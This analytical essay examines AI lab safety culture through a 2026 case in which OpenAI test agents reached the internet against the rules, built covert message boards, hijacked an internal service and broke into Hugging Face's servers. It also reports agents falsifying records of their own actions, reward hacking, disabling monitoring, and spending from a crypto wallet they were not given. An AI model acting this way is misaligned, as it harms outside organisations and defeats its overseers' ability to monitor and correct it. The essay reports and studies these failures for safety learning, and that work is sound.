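OpenAI had many more security staff than OpenClaw and a clearer rule. It ran its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers that limit what a program can reach. In most training and testing, the agents were supposed to work separately, and many were supposed to have no internet access. Most public information about how these safeguards failed comes from OpenAI's own summary and a longer technical report.

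On May 12, 2026, an agent in training couldn't get a file it needed, so it left a note requesting it on an internal service that supplied many agents with software. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by May 26 some had also used the service to reach the internet, which was forbidden. An internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access at about that time.

A month later, agents taking a hacking test gained administrator control of the same service. A security tool raised an alert the next day, June 27. Staff traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the service as a message board. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required."

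The agents' heavy use crashed the service on July 4. This time the staff found the administrator-level break-in, took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and closed the routes they knew about. They reported the flaw to the software's maker on July 6, following the custom of coordinated disclosure. OpenAI writes that the leaders handling the response did not yet understand why the message board mattered, which the repair happened to erase. The hacking tests resumed on July 7, and agents had set up a new board by the next day.

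From July 11 to 13, agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on July 20, after a separate alert, and said so publicly the next day.

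### What METR found

OpenAI invited two employees of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and one from the research group Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

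No outsider had injected instructions. Many of the agents were assigned a flaw that couldn't be exploited, so they looked for ways to trick the scoring program instead. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Hugging Face thought they were after the answers to the test, but METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce those. They had also read that the program would check how they got each answer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

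In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. All the falsifications METR found were small experiments, but it warned that more elaborate ones would be harder to detect.

The investigation covered little of what OpenAI's staff did. OpenAI and METR agreed to leave out the effectiveness of the safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry and its planned remedies. METR also didn't examine the events in May or whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR says the report notes every important removal. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, which it needed because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read.

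METR's investigators also say they knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgement calls during drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. An evaluator that depends on companies' goodwill can hardly avoid this pressure. The public still depends almost entirely on OpenAI's account of the decisions made in May, June and early July.

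### Did a standard slip?

As in Vaughan's description of NASA, OpenAI had a standard, its staff knew that agents had violated it, and work continued. Her account also requires that people find a reason to consider the violation acceptable, but OpenAI hasn't published the reasoning behind the advice of June 27. The on-call staff may have decided that some forbidden messages were tolerable in a hacking test, much as Thiokol decided that an O-ring could stand a little erosion. Or they may have thought that the sandbox was still containing the agents and that somebody would investigate later.

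OpenAI's repair in July resembles Thiokol's response to the first burned O-ring. Thiokol blamed holes in the putty and began testing how workers laid it. OpenAI's staff closed the routes that agents had used and restarted the tests two days later. Both were sensible repairs of a local fault, but OpenAI's agents still tended to look for a way out, and they found another one.

Some of the evidence fits poor communication better than a gradual lowering of standards. A team saw the message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the outage in July didn't understand what it meant. People can't come to see a danger as normal if nobody explains it to them. The two failures often occur together, since NASA's senior reviewers also knew only what the project's engineers told them.

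The period at OpenAI was also short. NASA had more than four years between the first burned O-ring and the loss of Challenger to accept one exception after another. OpenAI is known to have decided once to let a run continue and once to resume after repairs. There is no public evidence that staff compared each violation with the last one they had tolerated, and it is not publicly known whether anyone objected.

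A slower change may have taken place in training. AI researchers have long known that models find unintended ways to get a high score, which they call reward hacking. Most of these tricks are simple, such as looking up the answer on a public website. But when OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model behind the attack, it found that more complex cheating had increased and that the training had rewarded it. Yoshua Bengio made a similar point in a September essay, writing that when a scoring program misses a cheat, "it pays out anyway" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

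"We have become numb to all this," Zvi Mowshowitz wrote on his blog, thezvi, about an OpenAI report on misbehaving models. He thought people in the field now expect such behaviour and respond only when it interferes with a product they want to release. He describes an attitude and doesn't document decisions, but that attitude is probably the best candidate for normalized deviance in the episode. Researchers had decent reasons to tolerate reward hacking while it was mostly harmless and hard to eliminate. Then the models became capable enough that the same tendency led them into another company's servers.

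### Nineteen published cases

OpenAI had told a software maker about a flaw within days, but it had no comparable routine for telling the public what its own agents had done. In one case, agents had been using a German-language coding wiki as a message board since mid-May and had edited it more than 15,000 times. OpenAI did not disclose this for weeks, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. After outside researchers published the evidence in September, the company said it had not disclosed the case because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared," according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

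That explanation is uncomfortably similar to NASA's reasoning that damage resembling earlier damage needed no special attention. OpenAI was, however, explaining why it hadn't publicized the edits, not saying that they were acceptable, and it was busy with the break-in at the time. Even so, a second case of the same kind is important news if the first one ended with an attack on another company.

OpenAI then promised a regular system of disclosure and launched it on September 17. It admitted that its earlier reports had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In one of the first six cases, an unreleased version of its Astra model wrote notes telling itself to disregard its normal constraints. In another, a different model made up earnings figures for a California county after failing to find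 real ones. The system is voluntary, so OpenAI can still withhold cases. OpenAI noted that the industry has no common standard for such reports and said it hoped to develop one with other companies and regulators.

By mid-October the list had grown to 19 cases. The earliest dated from January, but most had happened in May or June. OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. One agent had downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused its request. OpenAI did not name the website. The program that graded this agent's work marked some of its answers correct, so it didn't consistently penalize what the agent had done.

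In another case from June, a model paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. Its written reasoning included doubts about whether it had permission, followed by a description of the money as "effectively abandoned." Sykes and Matza would call this denial of injury if a delinquent said it. But models learn from human writing, including people's excuses, so the resemblance doesn't show that this model held a norm and felt a need to justify breaking it.

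OpenAI's staff can't have grown used to behaviour they had not seen, so their late discovery of it suggests weak monitoring rather than slipping standards. The nearly empty list of incidents before the summer was also little reason to think the agents were under control, because nobody had been watching many of them closely. OpenAI had programs that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it didn't run them on the hacking tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

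### The lawsuit

In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This may be especially serious because OpenAI's plan for preventing a second break-in relies heavily on monitoring. OpenAI deserves credit for finding the problem and announcing it. A month later the company published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

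On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and gave the public a misleading picture of its safety work. OpenAI had admitted to state investigators that it lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times, according to the complaint, but had told the public about only 27 of these incidents. The state wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, along with $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation.

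The gap between 80 and 27 looks bad, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI concealed anything. The company may still have been investigating some of the incidents, or may have thought some too minor or too repetitive to publish. It has already given that last reason for the German wiki. Until the unpublished cases come out, only OpenAI and the attorney general's office can tell whether the company was holding back the worst ones.

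*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable." By July 7, another escape of some kind wasn't hard to foresee, since agents had reached the internet without permission in May and had taken over an internal service in June. But Bonta's description is too strong if it means the particular route the agents took, which combined several previously unknown software flaws. Warnings also look clearer to people who know what happened next. METR says that the July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, and the staff presumably saw many oddities that came to nothing. Still, OpenAI concedes, with hindsight, that some early signals should have triggered a faster response.

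A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to OpenAI's published reports and strengthened safeguards. The problem does extend beyond OpenAI, and METR notes that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too. But this is only a partial defence, because if every laboratory's agents ignore their limits, each laboratory had more reason to watch its tests closely.

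The case could fill some of the gaps in the record, because a court can order a company to hand over internal messages. Those messages may show why the run continued on June 27 and what the team that noticed the message board in May told its managers. That possibility may also make OpenAI's lawyers more cautious about what the company publishes.

### Publishing and slowing down

OpenAI's actions after July are its best answer to the charge that it has a bad safety culture. It stopped using the model behind the attack and restricted access to it. It also paused reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published its account on August 26. OpenAI says the work caused significant costs and delays, as one would expect if the pause was real.

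OpenAI now expects staff on duty to pause an activity if they receive a serious alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. They therefore need a reason to let a test continue, whereas on June 27 they apparently needed one to stop it. OpenAI also blocked models from the live internet during training and testing, and required monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in either. These measures address the failures in OpenAI's own account quite directly, but outsiders have not confirmed how well they work. Such confirmation matters because agents have already disabled monitoring.

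The slowdown was also limited, as OpenAI still announced Astra's release in September. This may have been reasonable, because the company's products have safeguards that the hacking tests lacked. Public evidence doesn't show whether anyone inside OpenAI argued for waiting longer.

Publishing incidents is a sign of safety culture, since people can't learn from a mistake that a company hides. OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in a day after making the connection, gave METR more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and released a long account of its own failures. Mowshowitz complained about numbness, but in the same post he praised OpenAI for pausing an internal deployment to build new safeguards and for describing the problem in detail.

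The security expert Marcus Hutchins was less impressed, calling the July announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Fortune (2026) reported three days after the announcement that executives at other AI companies were demanding more details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions. The regular disclosures began only after the researchers exposed the German wiki case. The reports are no less useful for this, but it suggests that OpenAI's openness depended partly on other people finding things out.

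NASA's engineers kept careful records of O-ring damage while the shuttle kept flying, so documenting a problem does not guarantee safety. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is therefore a more promising sign than the number of incidents the company has listed, provided that staff use the rule when a pause would delay an important model.

A careful company can look worse than a careless one if it publishes a longer list of incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases that an AI agent found by searching public documents. METR believes most of them happened during real use. Twenty-one cases came from Anthropic's reports on its own models, including 13 about Mythos Preview, and the other three came from an OpenAI blog post. These counts depend on what companies publish, so they don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's, or that other companies'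 agents never misbehave.

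## What separates the communities that disclose from those that tolerate harm

OpenAI published a list of its agents' misbehaviour, while archivists gave Civitai's banned models names like "Test model" so that nobody would recognize them. Both groups knew that what they had could hurt people, but they differed in whom they could hurt, who could hold them to account and what they stood to gain. All eight cases vary in these ways.

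| Case | People harmed | Their voice in the community | Can anyone trace the harm? | Is there a repair? | What earns status or money | Who can impose a cost | How easily dissenters can fork or leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security hackers | Users of flawed software | Some, as customers | Sometimes | Usually a patch | Credit, jobs, bounties | Employers, companies, courts | Easily |
| Game modders and attack sellers | Players, voice actors | Players yes, actors no | Mods easily, attacks rarely | Taking down the mod | Reputation, subscriptions | Mod sites, police, payment firms | Easily |
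| Face-swapping project | Mostly women in fake pornography | None | Rarely, except in crash reports | None once a video spreads | Popular code | GitHub, Google | Very easily |
| Civitai | Mostly women, famous and private | Almost none | Rarely once files leave the site | Deletion, but copies survive | Rankings, tips, bounties | Payment firms, lawmakers | Easily, by uploading elsewhere |
| Uncensored models | Strangers, mostly unidentified | None | Hardly ever | None for downloaded copies | Downloads, thanks, some fees | Hosting sites | Very easily |
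| Academic machine learning | People under surveillance, forum users | Very little | Bots easily, surveillance hardly ever | Limits on use | Publications, better results | Reviewers, conferences, ethics boards | Fairly easily |
| Laboratories that withhold models | Users of vulnerable systems | Partners have some | Sometimes | Patches, new encryption | Sales, prestige, trust | Governments, investors | Rivals can build their own |
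| AI agents | Users, other organizations | Users yes, outsiders little | Often, if someone keeps logs | Better isolation and monitoring | Capable products, high scores | Courts, regulators | Easily for hobbyists, by resigning for staff |

Eight chosen cases can suggest causes but can't prove them. With seven factors and only eight communities, some factor would probably match the outcome by chance. The communities also overlap, and Hugging Face appears in half of them. Most of the communities attracted attention because of a scandal or because their members agreed to talk to researchers. A group that quietly decided not to release something dangerous would have left little to study.

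### Which factors fit

The victims' lack of a say in the community best explains what happened to the actors. Nexus Mods told modders to assume that they needed one another's permission, but left actors to discover clones of their own voices and complain. It explains the attacks for hire least well, because many of the victims were players like the customers. Some children learned how to knock others offline after someone had done it to them, so knowing what the victims went through led them to take revenge rather than hold back.

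An actress can at least use her fame to complain in public, but many newer victims aren't famous, according to Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) in *From Celebrities to Anyone*. They collected 41 days of posts from a 4chan board where people request sexual images, and identified 24,105 AI-made images and videos. About 56 percent depicted people who weren't celebrities, compared with 4.7 percent in earlier research. The shift is probably smaller than it looks, because the earlier research included MrDeepFakes, which allowed only celebrities. The program used to tell celebrities from others was also wrong about 12 percent of the time in a test.

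Whether harm can be traced to a developer matters most in academic research, where GPT-4chan had one obvious maker but no developer is obviously responsible for a camera's false match. The face-swapping project fits this pattern least, because its crash reports linked the program to pornography and a leader tried not to read them.

A hacker who finds a software flaw can wait for a patch before publishing it, which may be why coordinated disclosure developed around software flaws and has adapted poorly to open-weight models. But many files of cloned voices stayed up until the actors complained, even though a modder could simply take them down, which is easier than fixing almost any software flaw.

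Security hackers are the best example of rewards shaping a community's behavior, because they came to have careers to protect. Money is least able to explain behavior on Civitai, where users uploaded AI models of celebrities for tips of a few cents. On the 4chan board, which Cui and colleagues describe as non-commercial, one person produced 780 of the images and videos, so thanks from strangers may be enough of a reward.

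Civitai, however, is the clearest case of a community that changed because someone had the power to penalize it. Such power achieves little without an agreed standard for using it. Academic machine learning conferences, for example, could have rejected papers on surveillance but had no agreed standard for doing so.

The ease of forking helps explain why the face-swapping project accepted harm, since its leaders rejected a filter partly because users would copy the code and remove the filter. It doesn't explain the hackers' behavior well, because coordinated disclosure became their usual practice even though anyone who disliked Bugtraq's rules could publish elsewhere. People who can easily leave a community may stay for the jobs and the respect of their colleagues.

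No single factor accounts for all eight cases. A combination of two fits best, which is that a repair exists and someone outside the community can insist on it. Both conditions hold for security researchers. A repair also exists for the encryption weaknesses announced in December 2026, but no outsider knows enough to insist on a date, and the companies have disclosed much less about them.

### Testing the already-available argument

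In most of the cases, developers argued that what their tools provided was already available elsewhere. If they were right, removing a large collection of models should leave users about as well supplied as before, and a tool that makes production easier should mostly replace older methods and leave the total amount produced about the same.

Civitai's ban tests the first prediction. Hawkins and colleagues had counted almost 35,000 models of real people on the site, and a reporter later found about 5,000 on Hugging Face, or 14 percent of that count. According to 404 Media, the reporter was working from a list of at least 50,000 deleted models, which would make the share 10 percent. Both percentages are minimums because the search covered one archive on one site.

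A small share of the files could still meet much of the demand. The models in Hawkins's count averaged more than 400 downloads each, so many private copies must survive. Many files were also close substitutes for one another. Wagner and Cetinic identified 8,243 people depicted by Civitai's 33,804 adapters, or at most about four adapters per person on average. If the archivists had saved one adapter for each person, 5,000 copies would have covered 60 percent of those people. Nobody has checked how many people the saved copies do cover. But the low share could also mean that few people wanted most of the deleted models, in which case losing them changed little.

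The figures for uncensored models bear on the second prediction. Production rose from about 89 original models a month to about 338 after a developer built a tool that automated the work. 10a Labs attributed 132 of the new models in the tool's first month, or 55.5 percent, to the tool. About 106 were made in other ways, slightly more than the earlier monthly average. The tool added to the supply instead of replacing older methods, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that anyone who wanted such a model could already make one.

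Growing interest or better models to alter may also have contributed to the rise. Some of the rise came from each person uploading more. Users of the tool published an average of 4.6 models each, compared with 2.1 for people who used one of the older methods. A fourfold rise in models also doesn't mean a fourfold rise in harm, because a fraudster who already has a good uncensored model gains little from 300 more. The argument that the capability is already available is therefore stronger for the latest model than it was for the tool.

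*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) calls this reasoning the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and answers it partly with research on piracy. Pirated copies stayed online, but one study it cites concluded that removing links to them from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent. The comparison is useful because many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers, who may give up if the tools are hard to find. The piracy research doesn't show how large the effect would be for deepfakes.

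Kamachee and colleagues also compare two image generators from 2022. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April and ran it on its own servers with filters. Kamachee and colleagues know of no large-scale use of it to make sexual images of particular people. Stable Diffusion followed in August as an open-weight model, and such images multiplied within months. Openness and weak safeguards probably explain much of the difference. But outsiders can't see everything people make on a closed service, and a technique for teaching a model someone's face from a few photographs appeared that September.

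The already-available argument combines the claim that something similar exists somewhere with the claim that another release does no added harm. The first claim is usually true, but the second is true only if people can already find and use the existing version just as easily. Davidson's React exploit came close to meeting that test, but few of the other releases did.

### Does forced compliance become conviction?

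Outside pressure usually worked faster than persuasion. Civitai kept its models of real people through years of criticism and removed them when payment companies and new laws left it little choice. 404 Media also credits its own reporting on the site for the change. But the effect of pressure can fade, as it did after the National Crime Agency stopped running ads that warned about booters.

Connor Leahy changed his mind about publishing his copy of GPT-2 after people argued with him, but he had asked them to. The hackers took about a decade to change, and companies encouraged the change with jobs and legal threats. Sincere belief may also have little effect on an organization's conduct. Transformer points out that Hugging Face executives wrote in Teen Vogue that non-consensual deepfake pornography must end "for good," yet the company hosted thousands of models of real people, many of them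 clearly intended for making it.

There is little sign that Civitai came to agree with the restrictions it complied with, since it hoped to bring the models back. The face-swapping project is more encouraging. Its leaders remember differently how the rules began, which suggests that people can come to regard a rule they adopted under pressure as their own. Software companies that now call their disclosure policies a social responsibility may have changed in the same way.

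A community may also come to believe in a rule as newcomers join. Kelty observed that programmers mostly acquire their ideology by taking part, so someone who joins after a rule takes effect may never learn that anyone resisted it. This requires lasting pressure and a community that stays together. Where leaving is easy, pressure can split people up instead of changing their minds. Civitai's archivists, for example, gathered on Discord, where newcomers learned how to save banned models.

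### How aviation keeps warnings visible

In 1974 an American airliner hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too soon. Investigators learned that another airline's crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and barely missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but not other airlines. Connell's *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* describes how this discovery led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976.

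A pilot, mechanic or controller who makes or witnesses a dangerous mistake can report it to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone in aviation. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, look for patterns and alert the industry. The Federal Aviation Administration, which does have that power, pays for the system and gives people who report their own violations limited immunity. The conditions NASA lists include filing the report within ten days and having no violation in the previous five years.

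By September 2017, people had filed more than 1,485,000 reports, and NASA had issued over 6,350 alerts, about one for every 230 reports. *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, a guide to incident-reporting systems, gives an earlier cost estimate of roughly $100 per report. The number of reports is good evidence that aviation workers trust the promise of confidentiality. It is weaker evidence that the system made flying safer, because aircraft and training improved over the same decades and nobody can observe how American aviation would have fared without the system.

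*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) provides more direct evidence. It used data from 1990 to 2007 and found that airlines learned from near misses, but only from kinds that people already knew could cause accidents. Madsen told The Daily Universe (2016) that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry does, but that ones they consider benign "might be slipping through the cracks."

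Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* gives an example of what Madsen and colleagues call normalization of deviance. Pilots had been landing at Burbank, California, with a steep, fast approach, which was risky because the airport's runway was short. The approach kept working until March 2000, when a Southwest Airlines jet crashed through a metal fence, crossed a street and stopped near a gas station.

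A report can also produce a workaround for one person without removing the hazard. One pilot landed with the wheels up because noise-cancelling headphones had masked the warning horn. The pilot recommended uncovering one ear during landing, which would not have made the headphones any safer. Another pilot, writing to the equivalent British reporting system, called flying with one ear uncovered a significant risk because crews then had trouble hearing one another.

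The worst failure came on January 29, 2025, when an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board found records of 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and commercial aircraft near the airport in just over three years. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the Federal Aviation Administration "could have used any time," FlightGlobal reported.

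FAA rules required an annual review of the helicopter routes, but the agency couldn't document any for the Washington area, according to Homendy's *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026). Local controllers had raised concerns, but the agency did not act on their recommendations, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB* reports that the board also heard that staff feared retaliation and that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad."

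An alarm about converging aircraft could be heard during 18 of the controller's transmissions in the half hour before the collision. According to research Homendy cites, an estimated 81 to 87 percent of such alarms are nuisances, and frequent false alarms may dull people's response to real ones. The controller still reacted to the final alarm within about six seconds. The NTSB recommended alarms that show how serious a conflict is.

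Aviation is therefore a useful but incomplete example. NASA's confidential reporting system can reveal a danger, but it has no power to require a repair. Connell explains that the system stays out of such decisions because people would stop reporting if they suspected it of bias. It also lacks the deadline that creates pressure for repairs in coordinated disclosure.

### What hobbyist projects can do

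It would be hard to offer hobbyists the kind of bargain that gives pilots immunity for reporting incidents. Immunity is valuable to pilots because the FAA can take away their licences, but nobody licenses the maker of an image adapter. NASA ASRS's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* observes that crews survive most incidents and willingly discuss them when assured of protection. Pilots also have a personal stake in safety because they will fly again, whereas the developer of a face-swapping program is unlikely to become its victim.

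Hobbyist projects have no managers, but they can choose whom to help. Refusing support takes little effort and leaves users free to run the software for any purpose (Freedom 0), though there is little evidence that it reduces harm. A project could learn more by counting the abuses its volunteers see, as the face-swapping developer could have done with his crash reports. It could also write down and date its rules, so that members can notice when they start making exceptions. And it could publish a contact address that works without an account, since the people a tool hurts are seldom members.

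Defaults probably matter more, because most users never change them, as the spread of Danbooru's sexual tags through captioning tools showed. A filter that is on by default won't stop someone who can edit the code, but it makes everyone else safer unless they look for a fork without it.

Hosts have the most power. Kamachee and colleagues call model developers and distribution sites "critical bottlenecks" because a small number of them supply a very large number of users. Each model has a digital fingerprint calculated from its contents, so renaming the file doesn't change it. 404 Media's reporter used fingerprints from the archive of Civitai's models to find renamed copies, and Hugging Face could check new uploads against the same list. People could defeat the check by altering a file slightly, but those who only copied and renamed files would have to do more work.

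How quickly a host cuts off access also matters. Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it deleted their models, which was considerate to people losing their work. But archivists used the time to copy files, and some shared a program that moved them to Hugging Face in batches. A host could instead block public downloads at once and let only the original uploader retrieve a file.

### What frontier laboratories can do

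A laboratory has managers who can stop a test and staff who investigate warnings, but it also has rivals. Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026) reviewed 333 sources for *The AI Safety Paradox* and concluded that pressure to deploy untested technologies can displace governance and assurance. Their search took 20 days and relied partly on news and social media, so it shows that the concern is common but not how often the problem occurs.

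Managers can resist that pressure better if they decide what risk is acceptable before they know what they would lose by stopping. Conventional risk management includes this step, but Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that emerging safety practices at the frontier often don't match established methods. With a written limit in June 2026, OpenAI's staff could have compared the agents' forbidden messages against it. NASA had such a limit for its O-rings and kept relaxing it, so any change to a limit should require a dated reason and approval from someone whose schedule doesn't depend on the decision.

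Laboratories could adopt aviation's system of confidential reporting almost unchanged. Their employees would report to an independent body that can't punish anyone, which would remove names and warn the other companies. Agents at more than one company have improvised message boards. Like the airline whose crew narrowly missed the mountain, the first laboratory to see this knows about a danger that other companies may also face.

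Competition would make this difficult. A European network for sharing confidential aviation reports closed in 1999 because parts of the industry didn't support it, according to *Motivations for Incident Reporting*. Laboratories would also fear lawsuits like California's, so a government might have to offer some protection to those that report promptly, as the FAA does. That protection shouldn't cover deliberate concealment, or a company could report a danger to escape responsibility for ignoring it.

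Some reports would be too dangerous to circulate widely, such as one that explains how an agent escaped its sandbox. Aviation faced a similar problem after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when NASA began receiving more reports about security and proposed a separate system with stronger protections. A similar system for AI could share the kind of failure with every laboratory and the technical details only with those that need them to fix it.

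The Washington collision shows that reports alone aren't enough. Each recurring warning needs a named person who must respond by a set date, and a separate body that can publicly disclose when nobody has responded. Keeping that body apart from the one that receives reports would preserve employees' trust. Laboratories should also avoid judging teams by how few incidents they report, because that gives managers the same reason to discourage reports that managers at the airport had.

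### Who can afford stricter norms

Stricter norms could give large companies even more control over AI. Security testing and vetted access cost money, and a company that can afford them may welcome a norm that expects them of every developer. Kamachee and colleagues, who want stronger safeguards, accept that staged release may burden academics and small developers more. In *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026), Smith, Patel and colleagues warn that AI development risks concentrating power in a few companies, and that those who define "responsible" release also decide whose values count.

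Large companies are not reliably careful either. Cui and colleagues cite a report estimating that people used Grok, a commercial chatbot, to make 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. Developers who treated closed models as safe and open ones as suspect would have overlooked this harm. Smith and colleagues recommend asking what risk openness adds compared with closed alternatives and existing technology. That question lets researchers test the argument that a harmful capability is already available elsewhere.

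A norm can place a lighter burden on some people than on others. Under coordinated disclosure, for example, an independent researcher has to report the flaw and wait, while the company has to write the patch. Many independent researchers already do this. Switching on a filter or removing the worst tags from a captioning tool takes similarly little effort. The most demanding duties could fall on the developers of the most capable models and on hosts with millions of users.

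Weak norms also do harm, often to people with less power than any hobbyist. A student whose classmate makes a fake nude image of her gains little from decentralized AI. A rule against hosting undressing tools would protect her without burdening a hobbyist who publishes a translation model.

The objection is harder to answer when a company decides which customers to trust. Anthropic and OpenAI can more easily vet a large bank than a self-taught security tester, but the hackers who forced Microsoft to take security seriously were more like the tester. The neutral board that the 2021 Stanford report suggested would help only if someone without an employer or a lawyer could afford to apply.
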